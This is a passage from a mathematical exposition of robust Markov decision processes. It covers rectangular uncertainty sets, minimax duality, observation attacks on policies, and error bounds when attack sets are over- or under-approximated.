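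The proof does not use convexity, because the adversary never needs to mix two tables. Mixing would not help the adversary either, because the one-step update for a fixed policy is linear in the transition probabilities, and a mixture therefore gives a result between those of the tables it mixes. In the example, the worst-case value is 1.42 whether $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1 or only the values 0 and 1.

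More than one table can be worst from a given starting state. If the process never reaches some state from there, the adversary's choice in that state doesn't affect the outcome, but it does affect the value of starting in that state. Grand-Clément therefore describes $v^\pi$ as the smallest worst-case value function, since it is the lowest in every state at once.

### The best policy

For s-rectangular sets, the meaning of the robust operator's fixed point $v^*$ depends on convexity and on how freely the adversary can choose within a state.

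| Compact uncertainty set | What $v^*$ gives | Policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular, convex or not | Best worst-case value over all policies | Stationary and deterministic |
| s-rectangular and convex | Best worst-case value over all policies | Stationary, perhaps randomised |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Best worst-case value over stationary policies | Stationary, perhaps randomised; a policy with memory may do better |

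The comparison with stationary policies holds for all three kinds of set. Any stationary policy satisfies $v^\pi=T^\pi_{\mathcal P}v^\pi\le T_{\mathrm{rob}}v^\pi$, and applying $T_{\mathrm{rob}}$ repeatedly gives $v^\pi\le v^*$. Let $\pi^*$ use, in each state, the action probabilities that attain the maximum in $T_{\mathrm{rob}}v^*$. This policy always exists because the decision-maker can choose probabilities separately in each state. It satisfies $T^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal P}v^*=v^*$, so its worst-case value is $v^*$.

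In an ordinary MDP, this would be enough, because no policy with memory does better than the best stationary one. But in a robust MDP, the decision-maker doesn't know which table it faces, and remembering what happened can help it find out.

Grand-Clément shows this with the two-action example when $p$ can only be 0 or 1. The best stationary policy takes each action with probability $1/2$ and has a worst-case value of 2.37. A policy with memory can do the same on its first visit to the starting state and then look at the outcome. If $a_1$ led to the good state or $a_2$ led to the bad one, $p$ must be 1, and the policy takes $a_1$ from then on. Otherwise $p$ is 0 and it takes $a_2$. After the first visit it always reaches the good state, so its worst-case value is

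$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx4.29.$$

A decision-maker who knew $p$ from the start would get 4.74. Finding it out costs only 0.45, half of the first discounted reward.

This policy works only because the adversary commits to one value of $p$. If the adversary knew the policy and could choose $p$ again at every visit, it could always keep the chance of reaching the good state at or below one half, and memory would not help.

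#### Convex s-rectangular sets

Suppose instead that $p$ can take any value from 0 to 1. The adversary can now commit to $p=1/2$. Both actions then reach the good state half the time, so remembering past outcomes doesn't help, and every policy gets exactly 2.37. The stationary policy that chooses each action with probability $1/2$ guarantees 2.37 against every $p$, so it is optimal even among policies with memory.

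The general result is a form of strong duality, which means that it makes no difference which side commits first. With $R(\pi,P)$ as the expected discounted reward from a given starting distribution, and $\pi$ ranging over stationary policies,

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

Minimax theorems give such equalities when both sides choose from convex sets and the payoff has the right shape, for instance when it is linear in each side's choice. The discounted reward is not linear in either choice, because the policy and the table affect it again at every step. The one-step update is, as long as the guess is held fixed. One can therefore apply a minimax theorem at $v^*$, one state at a time:

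$$v^*(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal P_s$ is the set of allowed transitions out of $s$. Let $P^*$ combine the choices that attain the outer minimum in each state. Because the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, it contains $P^*$. Under $P^*$, the equation above is the ordinary Bellman equation for the optimal value of an MDP with a known transition table. The adversary can therefore limit every policy, with or without memory, to at most $v^*$ by committing to $P^*$, while $\pi^*$ guarantees at least $v^*$ against every table in the set.

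Grand-Clément gives two proofs of strong duality. One applies a minimax theorem state by state, as in this section. The other uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that there is a policy and a table that are best responses to each other, much as in the classic proof that finite games have Nash equilibria.

A table that is worst for $\pi^*$ is not necessarily $P^*$. In the example, every value of $p$ is equally bad for the policy that randomises equally, but only $p=1/2$ also holds all other policies to 2.37. This value lies in the interior of the interval, whereas an endpoint is always enough against a single fixed policy.

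The optimal policy may have to randomise, but Grand-Clément shows that if $\mathcal P_s$ has dimension $d$, some optimal policy uses at most $d+1$ actions in state $s$. In the example, the allowed transitions out of the starting state form a line segment, so $d=1$ and two actions would be enough even if many more were available.

#### sa-rectangular sets

Here the adversary's problem splits into one minimisation per action. Let $\tilde P$ contain, for every state-action pair, the transitions that minimise the one-step value at $v^*$. This table belongs to the set because the set is sa-rectangular, and

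$$v^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big].$$

This is again the ordinary Bellman equation for a known table, so no policy can guarantee more than $v^*$. The proof doesn't use a minimax theorem, so it doesn't require convexity. Choosing a maximizing action in each state gives a deterministic optimal policy.

The table $\tilde P$ need not be the worst for every policy. It minimises the one-step values computed from $v^*$, and a policy with a different value function may have a different worst table.

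### Why exactness for all rewards requires rectangularity

Rectangularity is enough to make the fixed point exact. A converse in Grand-Clément's notes shows that, up to taking a convex hull, it is also necessary if the result is to hold for every reward function. The convex hull of a set consists of all mixtures of its members. For a compact set $\mathcal P$, the notes prove that three conditions are equivalent:

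1. For all rewards $r(s,a,s')$, starting distributions and discount factors, the average of $v^*$ over the starting distribution equals the best worst-case return over all policies, when the adversary may use any table in the convex hull of $\mathcal P$.
2. For any weights $U(s,a,s')$, a single table in $\mathcal P$ minimises $\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s')$ in every state at once.
3. The convex hull of $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular.

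Grand-Clément calls the second condition simultaneous solvability.

The convex hull in the first condition matters only when $\mathcal P$ is not convex. For example, when $p$ can only be 0 or 1, the hull is the whole interval, which gives an s-rectangular set. The fixed point, 2.37, is the best worst-case return over the hull, but the policy with memory gets 4.29 over the original two-member set.

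#### From exact values to simultaneous solvability

Suppose that the first condition holds, and take any weights $U$. The aim is to find one table that minimises the weighted sum in every state. Set $\gamma=0$, so that only the first reward counts. For action probabilities $x$ in state $s$, define

$$f_s(x)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s').$$

As a minimum of linear functions, $f_s$ is concave, so a linear function touches it from above at the uniform distribution $\bar x$. Let $g_s(a)$ be the coefficients of that linear function, and use the rewards

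$$r(s,a,s')=U(s,a,s')-g_s(a).$$

The correction makes $\bar x$ the best choice in every state. It doesn't depend on the next state, so it doesn't change the adversary's preferences against a fixed policy.

Now suppose each state is equally likely to be the starting state. By the first condition, the best worst-case return equals the average of $v^*$, which is the average of the separate minima under the uniform policy. The uniform policy's worst-case return cannot be lower than this average, and no policy can do better, so the two are equal. Under a table in $\mathcal P$ that attains this return, the expected reward in each state is at least that state's own minimum. Since the average over states equals the average of the minima, the expected reward in every state must equal that state's minimum. The uniform policy gives all actions the same weight, so this table also minimises the weighted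 sum in every state.

#### From simultaneous solvability to rectangularity

Suppose that simultaneous solvability holds but the convex hull is not s-rectangular. Its rectangular extension then contains a table outside the hull. Since the hull is convex and compact, some linear function takes a lower value at that table than anywhere in the hull.

To minimise a linear function over the rectangular extension, one can minimise it separately in each state and add the results. By simultaneous solvability, a single table in $\mathcal P$ attains all of these minima. The function's minimum over the hull is therefore as low as its minimum over the extension, which is a contradiction.

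The condition fails for the linked set $p=q$, which is the diagonal of the unit square. The linear function $p-q$ is 0 everywhere on the diagonal, but its minimum over the whole square is $-1$, at $p=0$, $q=1$.

To complete the circle, if the hull is s-rectangular, the result for convex s-rectangular sets shows that $v^*$ is exact over it.

A set can satisfy all three conditions without being s-rectangular. Grand-Clément takes the four corners of the unit square and adds the centre. This set contains $(0,0)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$ but not $(0,1/2)$, so it is not s-rectangular. Its convex hull is the full square, and a linear function on the square always has a minimum at a corner, so adding the centre does not lower the minimum the adversary can reach.

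#### Related results and their origins

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) show a corresponding result for policy evaluation in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For a convex compact set, the fixed point gives the exact worst-case return for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the set is s-rectangular. Their proof also uses linear functions. Minimising these functions over a convex set recovers its extreme points, and exactness implies that the minimisation can be done separately in each state.

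In his notes, Grand-Clément credits the work on policy evaluation to a 2026 paper by the same three researchers in *Mathematics of Operations Research*. He credits a related result on uniformly optimal policies, which are optimal from every starting distribution, to a 2026 paper by Axel Benyamine and colleagues. With at least two states and two actions, a convex compact set has such a policy for all rewards and discount factors if and only if it is s-rectangular. For a compact set that may not be convex, a deterministic uniformly optimal policy always exists if and only if the set's convex hull is sa-rectangular. Grand-Clément also cites 2025 work by Yan Li and Alexander Shapiro on rectangularity and duality.

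#### Exact answers without rectangularity

The equivalence concerns all reward functions together, so the limit may be exact for a particular reward function even when the set is not rectangular. For example, suppose that $p=q$ and that, at the fixed point, the adversary does best with a low probability in both states. It can choose $p=q=0$, which attains both minima, so the constraint $p=q$ does not affect the worst case.

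Grand-Clément and colleagues identify whole families of non-rectangular sets that give exact answers whenever rewards do not depend on the next state. In one family, every row of the transition table is a mixture of a few shared distributions $w_1,\dots,w_k$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^k u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

The non-negative mixing weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known. The adversary picks each $w_i$ from its own set, and the same $w_i$ applies to every state-action pair. The resulting set of transition models is generally not s-rectangular, because changing $w_i$ to alter one state's transitions also alters those of every other state that uses $w_i$.

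For a guess $v$, the expected next value is

$$\sum_i u_i(s,a)\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s').$$

Since the mixing weights are nonnegative, the adversary does best by minimizing each inner sum. These sums do not depend on the current state or action, so the same choice of $w_i$ is worst everywhere. The adversary can therefore attain all the one-step minima at once, and the fixed point is exact. If rewards depended on the next state, the worst choice of $w_i$ could differ between states, and the argument would fail.

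The fixed point is always the worst-case value for the rectangular extension. In these families it is also the worst-case value for the linked set, so a modeller who links the states in this way, hoping for a less pessimistic estimate, will not get one.

### Observation attacks

Liang and colleagues claim that the fixed point of $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the policy's true worst-case action value. Their appendix fully proves that $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a contraction, but it has only a few sentences on why the fixed point is the worst-case value. They argue that an optimal attacker makes the policy take the worst achievable action, so the resulting action values must satisfy the fixed-point equation.

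The claim is correct under the paper's assumptions, but the argument still needs to show that choosing the worst action in each state, as judged by the fixed point, minimises the long-run total reward. The worst action is not necessarily the one with the lowest immediate reward. Suppose that, in the running example, the adversary can force $a_1$, $a_2$ or a new action that gives a reward of 2 but breaks the machine, after which all rewards are 0. Forcing $a_2$ forever gives a value of 5, while forcing the new action gives only 2, although it has the highest immediate reward.

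The updates reach the value under this attack. Starting from zero, they give the working state the values 0.5, 0.95, 1.355, 1.7195 and then 2, where the value stays. The minimum comes from $a_2$ in the first four updates and from the new action after that.

#### The missing step

The proof again treats the adversary as the decision-maker in an ordinary MDP. The MDP's states are the true states, the actions available in state $s$ are those in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$, and the reward is $-r(s,a)$. Each action in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is the policy's response to some allowed false observation, so an adversary that can choose its false observation separately in each state can produce any combination of these actions across states. For uncertain transitions, s-rectangularity gave the adversary the same independence between states.

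Let $Q$ be the fixed point of $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and let $V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be its minimum over the attack set, as before. Taking that minimum on both sides of the fixed-point equation gives

$$V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)=\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')\Big].$$

Consider any adversary, including one that remembers the past or randomises. At step $t$, it makes the policy take some action $a_t$ in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t)$. By the equation above, the reward from that action plus the discounted expectation of $V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1})$ is at least $V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t)$. Chaining this inequality over $n$ steps gives

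$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb E\big[V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_n)\big]\;\ge\;V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_0).$$

With bounded rewards, the second term vanishes as $n$ grows. No adversary can therefore push the expected discounted reward below $V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_0)$.

The adversary reaches this value by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the minimum and a false observation that produces that action. Every inequality in the chain then becomes an equality. The same attack rule attains $V_{\mathrm{adv}}$ from every starting state, so $V_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the true worst-case value.

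The result for action values follows from

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s').$$

This is the lowest expected reward when the policy first takes $a$ and interference begins at the next step. Liang and colleagues' formal definition is slightly ambiguous because it fixes the first action at $a$ but also writes the first reward as if the attacker had chosen the action. The theorem requires the first reward to be $r(s,a)$.

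An attack set is often a finite list of actions, which is not convex. The lack of convexity causes no problem here, as with uncertain transitions and a fixed policy. The results about the best policy under uncertain transitions do not carry over, because attack sets depend on the policy.

#### The conditions

The attack set describes the adversary's options only if the policy is deterministic. Suppose that, for every reading the adversary can produce, a policy takes $a_1$ or $a_2$ with probability $1/2$ each. Both actions can occur, but the adversary cannot force either one. The expected reward is 0.75 per step, so the true worst-case value is 7.5. An update that allowed the adversary to pick $a_2$ every time would give 5. The update for a randomised policy therefore takes its minimum over action probabilities instead of actions.

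The policy must also have no memory. If it responded to the sum of its last two sensor readings, two false readings of 1 would add up to 2 and produce $a_3$, which a single false reading cannot produce. Starting after a true reading of 0, the adversary could force $a_2$ once and $a_3$ from then on, for a total reward of 0.5 instead of 5. Including the previous reading in the state restores the result, because the adversary's process then tracks how each false reading affects later choices.

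The adversary must know the true state and be free to choose any allowed false observation at every step, whatever it did before. It must also know the policy and the environment well enough to find the worst choices. Only the proof that it can reach $V_{\mathrm{adv}}$ uses these assumptions. For an adversary with less information or freedom, such as one that can attack only a limited number of times, the fixed point is still a lower bound on the true worst case, which may be higher.

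The minimum over the attack set must exist. If there is only an infimum, the adversary can choose an action within $\delta$ of it at every step, with a total error of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the fixed point is still the greatest lower bound on the reward, even if no attack attains it.

Finally, the attack set must contain exactly the actions that the adversary can force. The lower bound requires that the set omit none of them, and the proof that an adversary can reach the bound requires that it include no others.

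## Proof of what enlarging or shrinking the attack set does

If the updates use a set other than the true attack set, they still converge, but possibly not to the true worst-case value. An over-approximation can only lower the limit, and an under-approximation can only raise it. How far the limit moves depends on how harmful the wrongly included or omitted actions are and how often the adversary would use them.

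Fix a deterministic policy. Let $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be its true worst-case action values, the fixed point of $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and let $V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be their minimum over the true attack set, as before. For each state $s$, let $\hat A(s)$ be a set that contains $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$. Write $\hat T$ for the update that uses $\hat A$, $\hat Q$ for its fixed point, and $\hat V(s)$ for the minimum of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over $\hat A(s)$.

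### The direction of the error

A minimum over a larger set is never higher, so $\hat TQ\le T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q$ for every guess $Q$. At the true worst-case action values this gives

$$\hat TQ_{\mathrm{adv}}\;\le\;T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}\;=\;Q_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

As in the lower-bound proof for uncertain transitions, applying the monotone operator $\hat T$ repeatedly gives a nonincreasing sequence from $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to $\hat Q$. Hence $\hat Q\le Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for every state and action. The state values follow:

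$$\hat V(s)=\min_{a\in\hat A(s)}\hat Q(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}\hat Q(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)=V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s).$$

The proof uses only the fact that one set contains the other, so it also covers under-approximations, where the true attack set is the larger set. For a randomised policy, the same argument works if we replace actions with the action probabilities that false observations produce.

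In the running example, the three sets give the following fixed points.

| Set in the update | Relation to the true set | Action values for $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a_1\}$ | Under-approximation | 10, 9.5, 9 | 10 |
| $\{a_1,a_2\}$ | True attack set | 5.5, 5, 4.5 | 5 |
| $\{a_1,a_2,a_3\}$ | Over-approximation | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0 |

The 10 is the reward under an attack that could happen, because the adversary can force every action in an under-approximation. The 0 is the reward under an attack that forces $a_3$ forever, which no allowed adversary can do. The true value is therefore between 0 and 10, but this already follows from the rewards being between 0 and 1.

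A set that omits some true actions and adds some false ones can err in either direction. In the example, the set $\{a_1,a_3\}$ omits $a_2$ and gives a value of 0, which is too low. If we add an action $a_4$ with a reward of 0.8 that the adversary cannot force, the set $\{a_1,a_4\}$ also omits $a_2$ but gives 8, which is too high. To guarantee a lower bound, a method must therefore use a set that contains the whole attack set, not just one of about the same size.

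### When a larger set costs nothing

Adding $a_4$ to the true set, on the other hand, does no harm. Its worst-case action value is $0.8+0.9\times5=5.3$, and the minimum over $\{a_1,a_2,a_4\}$ is still the 5 that belongs to $a_2$. To state this in general, let $\delta(s)$ be the drop in the minimum at state $s$ when the larger set replaces the true one:

$$\delta(s)=\min_{a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)-\min_{a\in\hat A(s)}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)\;\ge\;0.$$

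The larger set leaves all worst-case action values unchanged if and only if $\delta$ is zero at every state that some transition can enter. The proof is short. Since $\hat T$ has only one fixed point, $\hat Q=Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly when $\hat T$ leaves $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ unchanged. The change it makes is

$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)-(\hat TQ_{\mathrm{adv}})(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\delta(s').$$

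The terms of the sum are nonnegative, so for $\gamma>0$ the sum is zero for every state-action pair exactly when $\delta(s')=0$ for every state $s'$ that has $P(s'\mid s,a)>0$ for some pair $(s,a)$.

If no transition enters a state $s$, a drop there lowers only that state's own value, by $\delta(s)$, so it matters only when the process starts at $s$. The value at a given starting state is unchanged if $\delta$ is zero at every state the process can reach from it when the adversary uses actions in $\hat A$, because those states form a smaller MDP. Grand-Clément similarly notes that a policy optimal for one starting distribution may act badly in states it never visits.

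The condition must use the true worst-case action values. An extra action can seem harmless when judged by its immediate reward or its value without interference, yet make the bound much looser. Suppose that in the running example another action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and moves to a second state. There the policy earns 1 per step without interference, but an adversary can reduce its reward to 0 forever. Without interference, $b$ is worth $0.9+0.9\times10=9.9$, more than the 9.5 of $a_2$. Its worst-case action value is 0.9, because the adversary can remove every reward after the first. If a loose approximation of the attack set includes $b$, the first state's computed value drops from 5 to 0.9.

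A similar case arises for uncertain transitions with the linked sets built from shared distributions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that replacing such a set with its rectangular extension does not change the worst-case value.

### The size of the loss

The one-step gap $\Delta$ is the largest value of $\delta(s)$ over all states. It measures what the adversary gains by having the larger set for a single step and the true set from then on. To find the total loss, we compare the two fixed points by way of $\hat TQ_{\mathrm{adv}}$:

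$$\begin{aligned}
\|Q_{\mathrm{adv}}-\hat Q\|&\le\|T_{\mathrm{adv}}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}-\hat TQ_{\mathrm{adv}}\|+\|\hat TQ_{\mathrm{adv}}-\hat T\hat Q\|\\
&\le\gamma\Delta+\gamma\,\|Q_{\mathrm{adv}}-\hat Q\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is at most $\gamma\Delta$ because the two updates differ by a discounted average of the drops $\delta(s')$. The second term uses the contraction property. Collecting terms gives

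$$\|Q_{\mathrm{adv}}-\hat Q\|\le\frac{\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

State values include interference in the present state, which adds one more drop of at most $\Delta$:

$$V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)-\hat V(s)\;\le\;\Delta+\frac{\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}\;=\;\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The running example attains both bounds, so no smaller multiple of $\Delta$ would be correct in general. The minimum of the true worst-case action values is 5 over $\{a_1,a_2\}$ and 4.5 over all three actions, so $\Delta=0.5$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bounds are 4.5 for action values and 5 for state values. Each action value falls by 4.5, from $(5.5,5,4.5)$ to $(1,0.5,0)$, and the state value falls by 5, from 5 to 0.

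The loss can also be much smaller than the bound. Since $\hat Q\le Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the state value falls by at least $\delta(s)$ in every state, so the largest loss over states is between $\Delta$ and $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the example with action $b$, $\Delta=5-0.9=4.1$ and the loss is also 4.1, although the upper bound is 41. The adversary can use $b$ only once, because the process then leaves the state for good, whereas it can use $a_3$ at every step.

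We can make this dependence on repetition exact. Let $\hat a$ be the action that the adversary with the larger set would choose in state $s$. Then

$$V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)-\hat V(s)=\big[V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)-Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\hat a)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\hat a)\big[V_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

The first bracket is at most $\delta(s)$. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself shows that the loss is at most the expected discounted sum of $\delta(s_t)$ along the path this adversary would produce. If the set is loose in only one state, with a drop of 0.5, and the process visits that state now and at every tenth step afterward, the loss is at most $0.5/(1-0.9^{10})\approx0.77$. Tightening the set therefore helps most in states that the process visits often and where the extra actions do substantial damage.

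Computing $\Delta$ requires the true attack set and the true worst-case action values, and anyone who had both would not need an approximation. There is a version that uses only computable quantities. Let $B(s)$ be an under-approximation, for instance the actions that a search over false observations has actually produced, and define

$$\hat\Delta=\max_s\Big[\min_{a\in B(s)}\hat Q(s,a)-\min_{a\in\hat A(s)}\hat Q(s,a)\Big].$$

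The true attack set lies between $B$ and $\hat A$, so applying $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to $\hat Q$ changes it by at most $\gamma\hat\Delta$. The same steps as before then bound the loss in state values by $\hat\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the running example, $\hat Q=(1,0.5,0)$. If the search has found only $a_1$, then $\hat\Delta=1$ and the loss is at most 10. Once it finds $a_2$, $\hat\Delta$ falls to 0.5 and the bound becomes 5, which equals the actual loss. If the search can produce a minimising action of $\hat Q$ in every state, then $\hat\Delta=0$ and the lower bound is exact.

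The same bounds hold in the other direction for an under-approximation, with its own fixed point in place of $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$. For $\{a_1\}$, that fixed point is $(10,9.5,9)$. Adding $a_2$ to the set lowers the minimum over the set by 0.5, so the error is at most 5. The error reaches this bound, since the value of 10 is 5 too high.

### Distances between sets

When actions are numbers, such as the torques of a robot's motors, one may know how far the larger set extends beyond the true one without knowing how bad the extra actions are. Suppose that every action in $\hat A(s)$ is within distance $\eta$ of some action in $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$. Because one set contains the other, the smallest such $\eta$ is the Hausdorff distance between them, a standard way to measure how far apart two sets are. Suppose also that the worst-case action values are Lipschitz in the action with constant $L$, meaning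 that

$$|Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a)-Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a')|\le L\,d(a,a')$$

for all actions $a$ and $a'$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Take the action that minimises $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$ over the larger set. Some true action is within $\eta$ of it, and its value is higher by at most $L\eta$. Therefore $\Delta\le L\eta$, and the state values fall by at most $L\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

The running example also fits this result. If we represent $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ by their rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the worst-case action value is the action plus 4.5, so $L=1$. The extra action 0 is $\eta=0.5$ away from the nearest true action, so $L\eta=0.5$, which equals $\Delta$.

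The constant $L$ comes from the rewards and transitions. Let $\operatorname{span}(V)$ be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of a value function. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over next states,

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p(s')-q(s')\big)V(s')\Big|\le\tfrac12\,\|p-q\|_1\,\operatorname{span}(V).$$

To see this, subtract the midpoint between the largest and smallest values from every entry of $V$. The left side stays the same, because $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1, and no entry is now larger in size than half the span. So if the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of action and the transition probabilities change by at most $L_P$ in the $L_1$ distance, one can take

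$$L=L_r+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,L_P\operatorname{span}(V_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

This fails in many robot simulators, where each action leads to one definite next state. The distributions for two different next states are at $L_1$ distance 2 however close the states are, so $L_P$ is infinite. One would then need the worst-case value to vary smoothly from state to state, and it may not. On the road that passes the bomb, a slightly larger steering error can prevent the agent from getting home. Where the value changes this sharply, a small $\eta$ does not imply a small loss.

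The inequality for $p$ and $q$ also gives the version for uncertain transitions. Let one compact s-rectangular set contain another, and suppose that for every table in the larger set there is a table in the smaller one whose rows are all within $\eta$ of it in the $L_1$ distance. Let $v^\pi$ and $\hat v^\pi$ be a policy's worst-case values under the smaller and the larger set. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the one-step minimum falls by at most $\gamma\eta\operatorname{span}(v^\pi)/2$, and the contraction argument gives

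$$\|v^\pi-\hat v^\pi\|\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\operatorname{span}(v^\pi)}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the example where $a_1$ reaches the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, consider again the policy that takes $a_1$ with probability 0.7. Suppose that $p$ is at least 0.1 but the modeller allows anything from 0 to 1. The true worst-case value of the starting state is $0.9\times0.34/0.19\approx1.61$, and the larger set lowers it to 1.42, a loss of 0.19. The span is 1 and $\eta=0.2$, since moving $p$ from 0.1 to 0 changes two probabilities by 0.1 each. The bound is therefore 0.9, nearly five times the loss. The bound is loose partly because lowering $p$ makes $a_2$ better while it makes $a_1$ worse, and partly because the process returns to the uncertain state only every second step.

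For discount factors close to 1, this bound can be almost useless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which puts a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ into the bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, an $L_1$ error of 0.01 gives a bound of 49.5, about half the largest possible value.

### Sets of value functions

The lowest value an adversary can achieve is part of the set of all values that can arise when the model's parameters vary. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2022) study that whole set in *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating problem is an aircraft flying through wind that switches between patterns. The wind is unpredictable but not adversarial, so the worst case is only part of what a pilot wants to know.

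They start from an update $h(V,m)$ that takes a value function $V$ and model parameters $m$, such as a table of transition probabilities. For fixed $m$ it must be a monotone contraction, and it must be Lipschitz in $m$. The set-based operator then applies the update to every value function in a set $\mathcal V$ with every allowed choice of parameters:

$$H(\mathcal V)=\{h(V,m):V\in\mathcal V,\ m\in\mathcal M\}.$$

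Li and colleagues prove that for a compact parameter set $\mathcal M$, $H$ is itself a contraction under the Hausdorff distance between sets. Repeated applications of $H$ therefore converge to a unique fixed set $\mathcal V^*$. If the parameters change from one ordinary update to the next, the guesses may never settle, but their distance from $\mathcal V^*$ shrinks to zero. A guess that starts inside $\mathcal V^*$ stays inside it.

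In the running example, let the parameter be the action that the adversary forces. With the true attack set, one update turns a guess $v$ into either $1+0.9v$ or $0.5+0.9v$. The fixed set is the interval $[5,10]$, because the first rule maps it onto $[5.5,10]$, the second maps it onto $[5,9.5]$, and the union of these is $[5,10]$. With $a_1$ alone, the fixed set is the single point 10, and with all three actions it is $[0,10]$. Larger parameter sets always give larger fixed sets, because they can still produce every value function that the smaller set can.

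Li and colleagues find the ends of the fixed set by taking the lowest and highest results of the update separately in each state, which gives two "bound operators". For rewards, the lower bound operator is the worst-case Bellman operator. Li and colleagues use costs, so their worst case is the upper one. The fixed points of the bound operators enclose $\mathcal V^*$ for every compact parameter set, but they need not belong to $\mathcal V^*$, because the lowest results in different states may require different parameters.

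Their containment condition rules this out. In policy iteration, attainability requires one choice to be worst in every state at once. The containment condition extends this requirement to every value function and to the highest results as well as the lowest. Both ends then belong to $\mathcal V^*$, and each is the value under fixed, allowed parameters. For policy evaluation, the condition holds for compact s-rectangular sets and for a deterministic policy's finite attack sets, whether true or approximate. For these sets, any error in the limit comes from having the wrong actions in the set, not from combining incompatible choices.

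Whether the condition holds depends on the policy as well as on the set. Li and colleagues give an example with four states in which the transitions out of two of them depend on the same number $\alpha$, so the set is not s-rectangular. In one of these two states, one of the available actions leads to the same outcomes whatever $\alpha$ is. For policies that always take this action there, only the other state's transitions depend on $\alpha$, and the condition holds. It fails for the ordinary Bellman operator, which chooses the best action in each state.

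### Choosing a policy by its lower bound

So far the policy has been fixed, but people compute worst-case values to choose a policy. Ranking policies by a lower bound may give the wrong order, because the bound is tighter for some policies than for others.

The policy in the running example has a true worst-case value of 5, but its bound is 0 if the only available set is the over-approximation with all three actions. A second policy ignores the sensor and always takes an action with a reward of 0.3. The adversary has only one option against this policy, so the policy's true value and bound are both 3. Choosing the policy with the higher bound therefore selects the second one, even though its true worst-case value is lower by 2.

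How much this can cost depends only on the best policy. For a given starting state, let $V(\pi)$ be the true worst-case value of a policy and let $\hat V(\pi)$ be its lower bound. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true value and $\hat\pi$ one with the highest bound. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because the bound never exceeds the true value, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's value and its bound, which is 5 in the example. This limit cannot be improved. If the second policy's action gave a reward of 0.001, its value would be 0.01, and choosing it over the best policy, whose bound is 0, would lose 4.99 in value. Loose bounds on the other policies do no harm, since they only make those policies less likely to be chosen.

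Choosing by an upper bound from an under-approximation is riskier. Let $U(\pi)\ge V(\pi)$ be such a bound and let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the highest one. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)\le U(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)\le U(\tilde\pi)-V(\tilde\pi).$$

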